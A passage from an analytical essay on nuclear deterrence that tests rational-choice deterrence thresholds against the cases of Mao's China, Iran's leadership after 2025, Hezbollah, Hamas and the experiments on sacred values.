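A threat to something else the opponent values might still work. Harold Brown, US defence secretary under President Carter, wanted to threaten the Soviet regime's military and political power as well as the Soviet population. Jervis objected that Soviet leaders would fear the destruction of the Communist Party only if they thought the regime depended on force, whereas leaders who believed their own propaganda would expect the party to grow back. Denial can also deter someone who is willing to die for a result, because dying without achieving it is much less attractive.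 It would not deter someone who wanted death for its own sake, though good defences could still limit the damage.

False beliefs don't change the threshold. Leaders can misjudge the size of the retaliation as well as its likelihood. According to Jervis, Japan's leaders had no doubt that the United States would fight after Pearl Harbor, but many expected a limited war and then a settlement. Hitler expected Britain and France to declare war over Poland in 1939, but doubted that they would keep fighting once Poland had fallen. Mistakes can also strengthen deterrence. In the 1930s, British planners overestimated the damage from each ton of German bombs by a factor of 25, which made Britain more cautious than an accurate estimate would have.

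Disordered judgement, such as panic or blind rage, is much harder to predict. Beardsley and Wilkenfeld (2025) report that leaders in international crises come under much greater stress, which affects their decisions, and that the early stages may be the most volatile because neither side yet understands the other's red lines. But leaders respond to stress differently. Knopf (2013), in *Rationality, Culture and Deterrence*, contrasts John F. Kennedy's deliberation and caution during the Cuban missile crisis with Stalin, who seems to have had a breakdown when Germany invaded in 1941. Pauly and McDermott argue that emotion can bring chance into a nuclear crisis even while leaders keep control of the decision to escalate. If so, a threat can frighten an opponent partly because nobody knows how an angry leader will react to it.

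When nobody is in control, a threat can fail even if the government is thoroughly deterred. A general who expects to be defeated in a civil war may have little to lose by firing a missile, even though the president has a whole country at stake. The table's figure of 81% assumes that the factions decide independently, but an attack by one could easily draw in the others. A pure accident involves no decision, so only safer weapons and procedures can prevent it.

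### Dror's crazy states

Yehezkel Dror, an Israeli political scientist, wrote the best-known book on extreme opponents, *Crazy States* (1971), with Nazi Germany as his main example. Clifton and Lustick (2026) write in *Israel Justified Its Wars by Calling Enemies “Crazy”* that he never defined "crazy" precisely. A contemporary review summarised his criteria as the aggressive pursuit of far-reaching goals that harm others, intense commitment to those goals, and a claim to moral superiority while breaking international norms.

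Dror also expected a crazy state to plan systematically, act effectively and learn from its mistakes. Such a state "can behave rationally in the instrumental sense", he wrote, in a passage quoted in the Middle East Forum's *Iran as a ‘Crazy State’*. His crazy state is therefore mainly one with a very large G. He most feared a nuclear-armed "crazy martyr state", for which C might be close to zero or even negative.

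Hitler fits Dror's description well, and his record suggests that denial can stop a leader with extreme aims. Jablonsky describes how Hitler sat through long conferences on invading England in the summer of 1940, then postponed the operation when his staff reported that the British air force was still at full strength. The next year he invaded the Soviet Union on the basis of terrible intelligence. He said later that he would have called anyone mad who told him the Russians had 10,000 tanks. His aims were extreme on both occasions, but in 1940 he had a reasonably accurate picture of the forces he faced. His outward behaviour was a poor guide to his state of mind, since he could fake a rage, as he did for the British ambassador in August 1939.

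The main problem with Dror's label is that it is easy to apply to an enemy. At the end of 1973, an Israeli military publisher published a Hebrew edition with a new chapter in which Dror described nearly all Arab states and movements as crazy, partly crazy or liable to become so. Yet Egypt and Syria had fought for limited aims in that October's war. Clifton and Lustick, who are strongly critical of Israel, think Dror's criteria now fit Israel better than its enemies. The Middle East Forum's article, which is just as critical of Iran, applies them to Iran. Because partisans on both sides can fit the criteria to their opponents, the criteria are of little help in judging which opponents a threat would deter.

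Dror recognised one source of this bias, an American tendency to see other countries as miniature or distorted versions of the United States, which makes unfamiliar behaviour look crazier than it is. The mistake can be dangerous because, by Clifton and Lustick's account of his book, Dror told normal states to stop trying to deter crazy ones and attack them pre-emptively instead. A government that hears itself called crazy has good reason to fear an attack, and that fear makes it harder to deter, whatever its original aims.

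### Leaders who think they have to attack

A leader who takes a huge risk may be acting rationally if peace looks worse. Jervis argues that states defending the status quo usually assume their opponents are tempted by gains, when those opponents often fear grave losses if they do nothing. In 1941 Japan's leaders thought the position they had built in East Asia would collapse unless they went to war. In 1950 China's leaders feared that an American army in North Korea would threaten China next. American leaders had no such plan and assumed everyone could see this.

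The earlier formula with a cost of waiting, S, covers these cases. The threshold is then (G + S)/(G + C), so pressure meant to strengthen deterrence can weaken it by raising S. If a defender announces tougher retaliation and imposes sanctions, and together these raise C from 100 to 120 and S from 0 to 40, the threshold rises from 9% to 38% (50/130), even though retaliation would now hurt the opponent more. The United States made this kind of mistake in the summer of 1941. It froze Japan's assets and cut off its oil to restrain it, but this helped to convince Japan's leaders that they had to fight soon. Knopf counts the idea that waiting has a cost among the most useful insights of rational deterrence theory, because it implies that a defender can sometimes prevent an attack by making peace look less frightening.

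Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein, the leading critics of deterrence theory, write in *Rational Deterrence Theory* (1989) that such theories generally assume a challenger calculates rationally, takes risks to maximise its gains, is free of domestic constraints, and knows whether it is the challenger or the defender. They argue that historical cases contradict all these assumptions. Stein found that Egypt's leaders had thought mostly about their own domestic and strategic problems and very little about Israel's interests. In 1969 they began a war of attrition along the Suez Canal, believing Israel would keep it limited, but Israel bombed targets deep inside Egypt. In 1973 they expected heavy losses and attacked anyway, because doing nothing seemed unbearable.

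The 1969 decision was a failure of judgement, but the 1973 decision fits the formula with a high S. Lebow and Stein's evidence is therefore stronger against the simple view that challengers are greedy than against rational choice itself.

Their account of how need distorts judgement is harder to reconcile with the theory. Knopf distinguishes two sources of error. Cognitive bias leads people to see what they expect, so a leader who has long thought an enemy weak will explain away signs of resolve. Motivated bias leads people to see what they want. For example, a president who needs a foreign victory to stay in office has a strong incentive to believe that the enemy will back down.

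Need and wishful thinking can together make a threat fail when neither would alone. Suppose the real chance of retaliation is 40%. A leader who would lose 20 by waiting attacks only if the estimated chance is below 27%, so an accurate estimate prevents the attack. For a leader who would lose nothing by waiting, the threshold is only 9%, so even a mistaken estimate of 20% prevents it. A leader who would lose 20 by waiting and also makes that mistake attacks, because 20% is below 27%.

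### Gambling to avoid a loss

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found a more predictable departure from rational choice, which they explained with prospect theory. People tended to avoid risk when choosing between gains but to accept it for a chance of escaping a loss. In a 1979 experiment, 80% of participants preferred a sure gain of 3,000 Israeli pounds to an 80% chance of 4,000, although the gamble was worth more on average. When the same sums were losses, 92% preferred an 80% chance of losing 4,000 to a sure loss of 3,000, although the gamble cost more on average.

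Whether a person sees something as a gain or a loss depends on their reference point. Knopf notes that this is often the status quo but can also be past glory, a future ambition or what others have. A leader whose country lost a province thirty years ago may still see regaining it as undoing a loss.

In later work, Tversky and Kahneman estimated that a loss weighs about 2.25 times as much as an equal gain, and that each further unit of gain or loss counts slightly less than the one before, following a curve with an exponent of 0.88. Applying these estimates to the standard example, without the theory's adjustment for how people weigh probabilities, a leader who sees a province worth 10 as a gain holds back once the chance of retaliation reaches about 6%, while a leader who sees it as a loss to recover holds back only at about 12%.

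The change in reference point therefore doubles the threshold, but a nuclear threat can still easily meet a threshold of 12%. On these numbers, prospect theory gives much less cause for alarm than fanatical aims do. The theory is also hard to apply, because outsiders can seldom be sure what reference point a leader is using, and the experiments involved sums of money instead of countries. Knopf reasonably concludes that an unexpectedly harsh or broad threat may backfire if it convinces an opponent that a bad outcome is coming anyway.

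### The successes that leave no trace

Achen and Snidal do not dispute that leaders misjudge things, but they argue that a researcher who mostly studies failures cannot tell how often deterrence works, or whether misjudgement makes it fail. Suppose that 100 leaders consider an attack, and that threats deter 90 of them. A historian who studies the other 10 finds serious misperception in 8 and blames the failures on it. But if 72 of the 90 who held back had misread their opponents just as badly, the rate of misperception was 80% in both groups and it made no difference. Few historians will have checked, because those 90 cases never became crises.

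Even well-known crises are hard to classify. Achen and Snidal mention the 1958 crisis over Quemoy, an island that Taiwan held and China shelled. One study treated it as a success for deterrence, another treated it as a failure, and Lebow left it out because he did not think it acute enough. Fearon (2002) describes a similar but larger dispute, in which Paul Huth and Bruce Russett counted 34 successes in 58 crises and Lebow and Stein accepted at most two.

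Fearon thinks that better classification would not settle the matter, because states choose which crises to enter. Suppose 100 possible attackers each have a threshold, the chance of retaliation that would deter them, and these thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. If they all think a strong defender has a 50% chance of retaliating, only the 50 with higher thresholds challenge it. An explicit threat then raises the perceived chance to 60%, and 10 of them back down. A weak defender starts at 5% and faces 95 challengers. Its explicit threat raises the perceived chance to 40%, and 35 of them back down. The weak defender's threats succeed in 37% of its crises and the strong defender's in only 20%, but the strong defender has deterred 60 attackers in total and the weak one only 40. Crises are a misleading sample because the opponents who are easiest to deter never start one.

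These replies seriously weaken any claim that deterrence usually fails, but they do less to reassure a government facing one particular opponent. As Knopf points out, assuming that people behave as if they were rational can work well for the average of thousands of buyers and sellers, but a defence planner has to worry about how one leader will act in one crisis. The psychological studies cannot predict that either, but they can show the planner mistakes that real leaders have made, and even a rare mistake matters when nuclear weapons are involved.

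### How much to know about an opponent

Keith Payne, an American strategist (not the Kenneth Payne who ran the simulated crises), argued in *The Fallacies of Cold War Deterrence and a New Direction* (2001) that American strategists during the Cold War had expected any sensible leader to be cautious when facing a nuclear threat. This assumption let them predict Soviet leaders' behaviour without knowing much about them, and made deterrence look more reliable than it was. Payne wanted governments to study each opponent's values, beliefs and willingness to take risks before depending on a threat.

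Payne's institute, the National Institute for Public Policy, still makes this case. In *Tailoring Deterrence*, Faris (2025) argues that historical studies show the danger of assuming that an opponent is a generic rational actor, and lists religion, ideology, psychology and domestic politics among the influences on its decisions.

This criticism applies strictly to an assumption about values. Rational choice theory allows opponents to want different things, but Knopf observes that in practice nuclear strategists tended to assume all states were equally anxious to avoid the destruction of their societies. Robert McNamara, for example, defined the damage needed to deter the Soviet Union as percentages of its population and industry.

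Payne's advice is sound but difficult to follow. Leaders hide what they value, some have not decided what that is, and their advisers disagree. A government that looks for cultural differences may also convince itself that an enemy is a fanatic, and Knopf thinks the assumption of rationality is a useful safeguard against that. Misjudging an opponent's values matters less for a threat to destroy nearly everything than for a limited one, because almost any leader will value something among the targets. But a larger threat does not help if the opponent does not believe it.

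### Two invented leaders

Two hypothetical leaders are each considering an attack on a state with a small nuclear arsenal. The first, a zealot, wants his followers to die as martyrs but badly wants his regime to survive. The second, a sceptic, is cautious and hates losing anything, but wrongly believes the defender is bluffing. Each would gain 10 from an unanswered attack.

If the defender threatens only the zealot's cities, the zealot cannot be deterred, because he counts his followers' deaths as worth +5. If the retaliation would also destroy his regime, which he values at 60, his net loss is 55 and his threshold is 15% (10/65). The defender therefore has to find out what the zealot values and be able to strike it. This may take better intelligence and more accurate weapons, and a regime that fears for its survival may be quicker to fire. But the zealot's sermons about martyrdom at least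 give the defender some warning that an ordinary threat to cities will fail.

The sceptic attacks because he underestimates the chance of retaliation, even though his caution makes him look much easier to deter. Retaliation would do him 100 units of harm, which he feels as 200, so a chance of retaliation above about 5% should be enough to stop him. The real chance is 60%, but he puts it at 3%, so he expects to gain 3.7 on average (0.97 × 10 minus 0.03 × 200).

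If the opponent sees only a 3% chance that the defender means the threat, the defender would need to threaten about 162 units of harm instead of 100, and the opponent might well take the bigger threat as a bigger bluff. Repeating the threat would also achieve little. If he thinks that a defender who means it would certainly make a stern speech, but that 80% of bluffers would too, hearing one should raise his estimate only from 3% to 3.7%. A step that he thinks only a quarter of bluffers would dare to take, such as sending submarines to sea in a dangerous crisis, should raise it to 11%, which is enough to deter him.

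The sceptic may therefore be harder to deter than the zealot, although nobody would call him crazy. His values are ordinary and the threat is aimed at things he cares about, so the defender has little reason to suspect a problem until the sceptic attacks. Jervis thinks that misjudging an opponent's credibility probably causes more failures of deterrence than misjudging its values, though he warns that it is hard to be sure. Unlike the zealot, the sceptic could change his mind if given good evidence, but he may explain it away if he is desperate for a victory.

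Israel's silence about its arsenal makes a sceptic of this kind especially hard to correct, because a government that admits to no nuclear weapons cannot easily display them. The sceptic could also point to the missile attacks that Israel has suffered without responding with nuclear weapons. It is unclear whether real leaders reason this way. Jervis found that scholars knew remarkably little about whether governments draw general lessons from a state's past restraint or judge each situation separately.

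## Evidence on ideologically driven states and armed groups

Governments have often thought they were facing someone like the invented zealot in the last example, who welcomed his followers' deaths. Before China's first nuclear test in 1964, Americans feared that Mao Zedong was such a leader. China has now had nuclear weapons long enough for us to compare that fear with what happened.

### Mao's China

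In November 1957 Mao told a meeting of communist leaders in Moscow that a nuclear war might kill half of humanity, but that the other half would survive, imperialism would be gone and the whole world would turn socialist. When China and the Soviet Union later quarrelled, Soviet leaders cited the speech as proof that he was reckless. China's government replied that he had been describing the worst outcome of a war that others might start.

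President Kennedy said in August 1963 that a nuclear-armed China could create a more dangerous situation than any since the Second World War. American officials discussed attacking China's nuclear sites, but President Johnson's advisers decided against it a month before China's first nuclear test. Graham (2011) writes that China in the early 1960s had all the characteristics of what people now call a rogue state, and that many analysts doubted whether deterrence would work against it.

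Once it had the bomb, China stood by its promise of no first use and kept a small arsenal for decades. Its riskiest act came in March 1969, when Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on Zhenbao, a disputed island in the Ussuri River. Soviet officials then hinted that they might bomb China's nuclear sites. Chinese leaders agreed to new border talks, but many of them left Beijing in October in case the talks were cover for a surprise attack.

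Mao, who had talked calmly about losing half of humanity, was therefore quite afraid of losing Beijing. But he had been willing to start a small fight with a nuclear superpower, so the case gives no reason to expect caution at lower levels of violence. It is also only one case, and nobody can say how he would have behaved if he had been losing a major war.

Mao's 1957 speech was poor evidence of his intentions because China had no nuclear weapons at the time. A government that cannot retaliate has good reason to sound unafraid, since visible fear would invite more threats. Suppose that one revolutionary leader in a hundred does not mind the destruction of his country. If all such leaders boast of surviving a nuclear war, and a third of the others do too, hearing the boast should raise the estimated probability that a leader is one of them only from 1% to about 3%. Even so, 3% may worry a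 country that a few bombs could ruin.

### The claim that Iran is a "martyr state"

Shia Muslims believe that a hidden imam will return before the end of the world, and Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, Iran's president from 2005 to 2013, often spoke of the imam's return. In August 2006 the historian Bernard Lewis argued in the Wall Street Journal that mutual assured destruction would not restrain leaders who expected the end of the world soon. For people with this mindset, he wrote, "MAD is not a constraint; it is an inducement." He suggested that Iran might do something dramatic on 22 August, a date linked to Muhammad's night journey to heaven. He called such an act far from certain, and none occurred that day.

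In terms of the earlier formula, Lewis was describing leaders for whom retaliation is a gain, so no threat could deter them. But he inferred this mostly from Ahmadinejad's religious beliefs. According to The American Conservative's *Myth of the “Martyr State”*, Mehdi Khalaji, who studied Shia theology for years in Qom, Iran, pointed out that the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, controlled foreign policy and Ahmadinejad did not.

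Critics of Iran also cite a sermon that Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani, a former president, gave in December 2001. He said that if the Islamic world one day had weapons like Israel's, the imperialists' strategy would reach a standstill, because a single nuclear bomb would destroy everything in Israel but would only harm the Islamic world. He added that it was not irrational to contemplate this possibility. Some listeners took this as a threat to win a nuclear war by outlasting Israel, while others took it as a claim about deterrence, since neither side can use its weapons in a "standstill".

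The sermon partly supports both readings, and Rafsanjani was speaking of the Islamic world in general, not announcing an Iranian plan. On either reading, he was comparing the two sides' losses, which a man who wanted to die would have no reason to do. He may have underestimated how badly Israel could hurt Iran, which is worrying, but better information could correct that mistake.

Michael Oren, Israel's ambassador in Washington, went further in 2009, saying that some Israeli experts believed Iran's leaders might accept the deaths of half their people to eradicate Israel. This is at least twice the share of the Soviet population that Robert McNamara thought he had to threaten. Grotto (2009) examined such claims in *Is Iran a Martyr State?* and found no real evidence for them. According to *How Bad Arguments About Iran Spread* (Scoblete, 2013), Grotto concluded that repetition had turned them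 into conventional wisdom. Grotto also argued that no government had ever knowingly followed a policy that would directly cause its own destruction.

Grotto's historical claim seems right about governments that can still survive, but it is less reassuring about a leader who has already lost. In March 1945 Hitler ordered the destruction of Germany's own factories, bridges and power stations, though his ministers and generals largely failed to carry out the order. Governments have also taken huge risks without expecting to be destroyed, as Japan did in 1941. Iran could start a nuclear war by mistake, or in its government's last days, even if it is not a martyr state.

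American politicians had said much the same about earlier enemies. Gizmodo's *No, Iran Is Not an Apocalyptic Nuclear Cult* quotes a congressman who said in 1993 that Saddam Hussein and Muammar Gaddafi seemed harder to deter than the Soviet Union had been. In 1998 Newt Gingrich, then speaker of the House, said that Soviet leaders "would not commit suicide" but that two or three other regimes might not be deterrable. The fear could still be justified in Iran's case, but the people expressing it have shown little ability to tell which enemies cannot be deterred.

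Isfahani (2026) makes a recent version of this claim in *Iran's ayatollah pushes the nuclear limits*, which calls Iran's government a "death cult" and urges the United States to destroy it. He works for the National Union for Democracy in Iran, an opposition group. His main evidence is a sermon from September 1980, in which Khamenei said that martyrdom and victory were both victories. Iraq had just invaded, and any leader would have wanted to convince soldiers that their deaths would matter. Isfahani also writes that the past year had shown how far the regime would go to stay in power, which is hard to reconcile with a wish to die.

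Iranian leaders use martyrdom politically. The Center for International Policy's *The Politics of Ayatollah Khamenei's Funeral* describes how they presented Khamenei as a martyr to frame the war as national resistance, and how they meant his funeral to show that the state's institutions had survived him.

### What Iran has done under threat

Iran's conduct is better evidence than its sermons. During its 1980s war with Iraq, it sent large numbers of young volunteers to die in frontal assaults, which shows a high tolerance for its followers' deaths. But in July 1988 Ruhollah Khomeini, the founder of the Islamic Republic, accepted a ceasefire because his commanders and ministers had told him that the country could not continue the war. He compared accepting it to drinking poison. Earlier that year he had ruled that the state could suspend even prayer and fasting if its interests required it.

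A more recent test is the regional war that began in October 2023, when Iran could have made enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb within weeks. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026) describes how its leaders used that position. Until about April 2024, officials praised Iran's nuclear capability in public and, for the first time, threatened to build weapons if its enemies crossed certain lines. As Iran's other defences weakened during 2024, its leaders seem to have concluded that such statements might provoke an attack. They then tried to lower tensions while quietly moving closer to being able to make a weapon. Early in the war, they had also tried to keep Hezbollah out of the fighting.

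This looks like the behavior of a government that responds to the risk of punishment. The account relies on open sources, and its author acknowledges that Iran's leaders did not all see things the same way. The evidence is only partly reassuring, because Iran continued some of the work its enemies were trying to stop. Its caution also did not prevent Israel and the United States from attacking in 2025.

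### Waltz's argument and the replies

Kenneth Waltz, one of the leading theorists of international relations, argued in *Why Iran Should Get the Bomb* (Foreign Affairs, 2012) that an Iranian bomb would make the Middle East more stable:

1. Israel's regional monopoly on nuclear weapons was the main source of instability, because it gave rivals a reason to seek their own.
2. Iran's leaders were sane people who wanted to survive.
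3. Nuclear weapons make their owners more cautious, because they know that they have become targets.
4. A nuclear Iran and a nuclear Israel would therefore deter each other, as other nuclear rivals had done.

Waltz also doubted that Iran would give a bomb to an armed group, because Iran could not control what the group did and might be blamed for the result.

Colin Kahl, who had recently been the Pentagon's senior official for the Middle East, replied in the same magazine. He agreed that Iran's leaders were not suicidal, but thought a nuclear bomb would make them bolder in supporting armed groups, because they would expect less retaliation. His main example was Pakistan, which had become more willing to back militants against India once it had nuclear weapons.

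Kahl makes the stronger case about smaller conflicts. Waltz cited Maoist China as a state that became much less aggressive after it got the bomb, but China ambushed Soviet troops five years after its first test. Waltz is more convincing on nuclear war itself. Neither man's argument depends on Iranian leaders being irrational, and Kahl's objection would apply even to an entirely secular Iran.

Waltz also said little about the dangerous years before Iran would have a secure arsenal, and the attacks on Iran in 2025 and 2026 came before it had even one bomb.

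### Assessments by officials

Many senior military and intelligence officials have described Iran's leaders as calculating. American intelligence agencies judged in 2007 that a "cost-benefit approach" guided Tehran's nuclear decisions. General Martin Dempsey, then chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, called the regime a "rational actor" in 2012. Ehud Barak, then Israel's defence minister, said in 2010 that the Iranians were radicals but "not total crazies" and would understand what might follow if they dropped a bomb on a neighbour.

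Benjamin Netanyahu took the opposite view in 2009, warning against letting "a messianic apocalyptic cult" control atomic bombs. Benny Gantz, Israel's military chief of staff, said in 2012 that Iran's leaders were very rational people, but that a bomb would still be dangerous in the hands of Islamic fundamentalists who might at times calculate differently.

These officials had access to secret intelligence, so their agreement is some evidence, but they also had policies to defend. An Israeli prime minister seeking support for stopping Iran's programme had reason to stress the fanaticism of Iran's leaders, and generals who doubted that an attack was wise had reason to stress those leaders' caution. All of them were describing Ali Khamenei's government, which no longer exists in the same form.

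### Iran's nuclear debate since 2025

For more than two decades, Iranian officials cited a fatwa (religious ruling) by Khamenei to show that Iran did not want nuclear weapons. He gave it in the early 2000s and repeated it in 2019 but never issued it in writing (Hafezi and McDowall, 2026, *Iran hardliners ramp up calls for a nuclear bomb, sources say*). Johnston (2026), in *Religion and the Iranian Nuclear Question*, thinks the fatwa did restrain Iran and helps explain why inspectors found no evidence of active weapons work. Isfahani counters that Khamenei had banned only the use of such weapons and officials misrepresented this as a ban on having them.

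Iran's public debate had begun to change before the wars. Ifri found that Iranian statements hinting at a nuclear deterrent increased markedly from early 2024, as the fighting in Gaza made the region less secure. But the risk of attack discouraged open support for a bomb. One participant quoted in the Stimson Center's *Iranians Debate Whether It’s Time to Develop Nuclear Weapons* warned that any Middle Eastern country openly seeking a bomb "will be targeted".

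That argument lost much of its force once Iran had been attacked without having a bomb. In October 2025 Ali Shamkhani, an adviser to Khamenei, said on Iranian television that if he could return to his time as defence minister under President Mohammad Khatami, he would support building one. *From Nuclear Threshold to Nuclear Weapons?*, an August 2026 study of Iran's nuclear doctrine by the Israeli institute INSS, opens with this remark. The remark does not show that Iran has decided to build a bomb, and President Masoud Pezeshkian was still saying in November 2025 that Iran did not seek one, according to Iran International's *Tehran's nuclear rhetoric fuels fears of renewed conflict* (2025).

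Khamenei, who had issued the fatwa against nuclear weapons, was killed on the first day of the 2026 war. By late March, state television was broadcasting calls for a bomb, and a news agency close to the Revolutionary Guards wanted Iran to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A senior Iranian source told Hafezi and McDowall that Iran had still not decided to build one. In July, state-run Press TV was still praising the fatwa in *Imam Khamenei's historic fatwa against nuclear weapons through lens of civilization-building jurisprudence* (2026).

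By October, Sharifi judged in *Influential Iranian Officials Openly Call For A Nuclear Bomb* that Khamenei's death had weakened the political taboo, even if it had not cancelled the ruling. On 30 October Mohammad Javad Haj-Aliakbari, who chairs the council that nominates Iran's Friday prayer leaders, called a revision of the nuclear doctrine a "national demand". Three weeks later a senior general said that religious rulings on the bomb could change (Goldberg 2026, *Could Iran legalize nuclear bombs?*). In early December the foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said there was no longer any such fatwa (Hindustan Times 2026, *‘No fatwa anymore’*).

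Some of this may be bargaining. Iranian officials have been threatening for two decades to leave the treaty without doing it, and they could offer to restore a lapsed ban. But the direction is clear. If officials can drop a religious ban when circumstances change, it was never a dependable restraint, and it is also harder to believe that religious doctrine commits them to an apocalyptic war. An entirely secular theory of deterrence would predict that Iran would want a bomb after two attacks by nuclear-armed states.

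### Who decides now

Mojtaba Khamenei succeeded his father as supreme leader in March 2026. According to Isfahani, nobody outside the government had verified a new photograph, recording or video of him by November. On 31 October his website reported that he had met the heads of the armed forces, the army and the Revolutionary Guards and ordered them to answer any threat with "no geographical limit". The website gave no date or place for the meeting.

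The Guards appear to have gained most from the change. Hafezi and McDowall's sources described them as dominant and said the Guards and the political leadership disagreed about whether seeking a bomb was wise. Civilians are still voicing their views. In July, the president's son and adviser, Youssef Pezeshkian, wrote about balancing military aims against a weak economy, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

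Most of the evidence that Iran's leaders are cautious dates from the rule of one man, who made the important decisions for over thirty years. If the Guards now make those decisions, their values matter more than his did, and outsiders know less about how they would weigh the loss of Tehran against the loss of their own power. The son's absence also makes it hard to know who would receive a warning in a crisis and whether that person could stop a missile launch.

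### What armed groups have to lose

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many analysts concluded that deterrence could not work against terrorists. *Deterring Terrorism* (Trager and Zagorcheva, 2005) identifies three reasons given for this view: terrorists are irrational, they are willing to die, and they have no "return address" to strike. The paper answers that terrorist groups usually rank their goals and choose tactics that serve those goals, even when individual members act irrationally.

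They also look beyond the suicide bomber, whom almost nothing can deter on the day of an attack. A large attack also needs leaders, financiers, suppliers and recruiters, some of whom have comfortable lives to lose. Threats against them work best early in a plot, when success is still uncertain. Suppose a financier would gain 50 from a successful attack and lose 100 if punished. When the plot has a 10% chance of success, a risk of punishment above 5% is enough to keep him out. Once the chance of success reaches 80%, the risk has to be above 40%.

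Trager and Zagorcheva propose deterring a group's most committed members by threatening its cause instead of their lives. For example, the Moro Islamic Liberation Front in the Philippines wanted self-rule for its region much more than it wanted to help al-Qaida. The American and Philippine governments could therefore accommodate some of its aims and threaten to withdraw the concession if it worked with al-Qaida. This requires an offer as well as a threat, because a group that expects the same punishment whatever it does has no reason to hold back.

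### Hezbollah and Hamas before and after October 2023

Hezbollah's record suggests that an armed group with strong religious beliefs can respond to threats. In 1996 Israel bombed southern Lebanon to break the group, and about 400,000 people fled. Hezbollah kept firing rockets into northern Israel throughout the operation and went on attacking Israeli troops in Lebanon. But the operation ended with a written understanding that both sides would spare civilians. Trager and Zagorcheva cite this conflict as an example of deterrence limiting violence without ending it.

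After the 2006 war with Israel, Hezbollah's leader, Hassan Nasrallah, said he would not have ordered the capture of two Israeli soldiers if he had thought there was even a 1% chance that it would lead to such a war. He may have been trying to placate Lebanese who blamed him for the damage, but the border then stayed mostly quiet for 17 years. Daniel Sobelman argued in *Learning to Deter* (2017) that the two sides had learned to make clear, believable threats and were deterring each other.

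The arrangement between Israel and Hezbollah partly survived October 2023. Hezbollah began firing the day after the Hamas attack but limited its strikes for almost a year, and Israel also limited its strikes at first. In September 2024 Israel escalated sharply and killed Hezbollah's leader, Hassan Nasrallah. The group's restraint had not protected him, which may make a similar offer harder to believe next time.

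Deterrence worked much less well against Hamas. Before 2023, Israel's strategy in Gaza was to weaken the group every few years and deter it for a while in between, which Efraim Inbar and Eitan Shamir called "mowing the grass" in a 2014 article. Hamas governed a territory of two million people, so Israel knew where to retaliate and Hamas had a good deal to lose. Six days before Hamas attacked on 7 October 2023, Israel's national security adviser, Tzachi Hanegbi, described the group as very restrained.

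In October 2024 The New York Times reported on minutes that Israeli soldiers had found in Gaza, from ten secret meetings of Hamas leaders. The leaders had avoided major clashes for two years to make Israel think they wanted calm, and had delayed the attack while they tried to persuade Iran and Hezbollah to join. Their restraint looked like successful deterrence but was a calculated part of their plan. Trager and Zagorcheva had allowed for "temporary deterrence", in which a group holds back while it prepares for something larger. They thought this could sometimes help the defender by giving it more time to act, but the defender has to notice that the group is preparing.

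The minutes are unusually direct evidence because the leaders were talking to each other. However, they cover only Hamas, and they reached the public through its enemy, Israel. They also don't show whether Hamas misjudged Israel's response or foresaw it and accepted the harm to Gaza. Misjudging the response would make its leaders more like the sceptic in the earlier example, while accepting the harm would make them more like the zealot.

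### Why a nuclear threat has no clear target

A nuclear weapon is a poor means of punishing such groups, even apart from the fallout on nearby Israeli towns. Hamas's leaders were in tunnels or abroad, and most of the people a bomb would kill had no say in the attack. The threat is also too extreme to be credible as an answer to rockets or a raid. Trager and Zagorcheva recommend putting a group's cause at risk, but a nuclear strike could strengthen that cause.

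Israel could threaten the group's patron instead. Iran has cities and a government that wants to survive, and Trager and Zagorcheva think a powerful state can usually deter sponsors from supporting very large attacks. But patrons do not fully control their clients. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* cites evidence that Iran did not direct the 7 October attack, though a few senior officials may have been generally aware of it beforehand. If so, nuclear retaliation against Tehran would have punished a government for an attack it had not ordered. A patron that expects punishment whether or not it restrains its clients has less reason to restrain them.

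A last-resort nuclear threat would be most useful against a patron considering giving an armed group a nuclear weapon. The punishment would be proportionate to the stakes, and the patron would have to worry that investigators might trace the material back to it.

### The experiments on sacred values

Psychologists have directly tested whether people with strong moral commitments weigh costs and benefits in the usual way. A sacred value is one that a person refuses to trade for material gain. *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (Ginges, Atran and colleagues, 2007) reports experiments run within surveys of 601 Jewish settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, about half of whom identified with Hamas or its smaller ally Islamic Jihad.

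All the participants opposed the compromises they read about. The researchers distinguished "absolutists", who would reject a compromise whatever the benefit to their people, from participants who were strongly opposed but not absolute. Absolutists made up 46% of the settlers, 54% of the students and around 80% of the refugees. The researchers then randomly assigned each participant one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal to respond to. The table gives one example for each group.

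| Group | Basic deal | With a material benefit | With a symbolic concession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settlers | Israel gives up 99% of the West Bank | The United States pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up their claim to a right of return |
| Refugees | Palestinians give up the right to return to homes in Israel | The United States and Europe pay Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel gives up what it sees as its sacred right to the West Bank |
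| Students | Palestinians give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | Israel pays each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for 10 years | Israel formally gives up the same sacred right |

Adding a material benefit to the deal made non-absolutists less angry and less supportive of violence, as an economist would expect, but had the opposite effect on absolutists. In some versions the benefit was a life free of violence, so the offer of money cannot fully explain the absolutists' reaction.

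Symbolic concessions had the opposite effect on absolutists. Among the students, a concession cut the odds of intense anger and disgust roughly in half. If 50% would otherwise have felt that way, the share would fall to about 34%. Among the refugees, the odds of feeling joy at a suicide attack also fell by about half, and among the settlers, the odds of intense support for violence fell by three-quarters. Participants did not think these deals were any more likely to work, so the concession itself seems to have mattered to them.

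### From offers to threats

Ginges and colleagues suggest that disincentives may backfire in the same way as incentives, but they tested only incentives. Morteza Dehghani and colleagues came closer to testing threats in *Sacred Values and Conflict over Iran's Nuclear Program* (2010). They found that nuclear energy had become a sacred value for a small but substantial share of Iranians, and that both rewards and punishments made these people angrier. They did not find this effect for nuclear weapons. Their survey long predates the wars of 2025 and 2026, so it may understate how strongly Iranians now feel about a bomb.

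*What Sustains Wars* takes the idea further, warning that programmes that use material incentives or punishments to win over committed fighters could backfire. The warning is reasonable for demands that someone give up a sacred claim, but the Samson Option involves a much smaller demand, that an enemy not destroy Israel. A Hamas supporter can refrain from attacking and still believe in the right of return, and an Iranian general can do the same and still reject Israel's legitimacy. A last-resort threat should therefore provoke less anger than an ultimatum over Jerusalem would.

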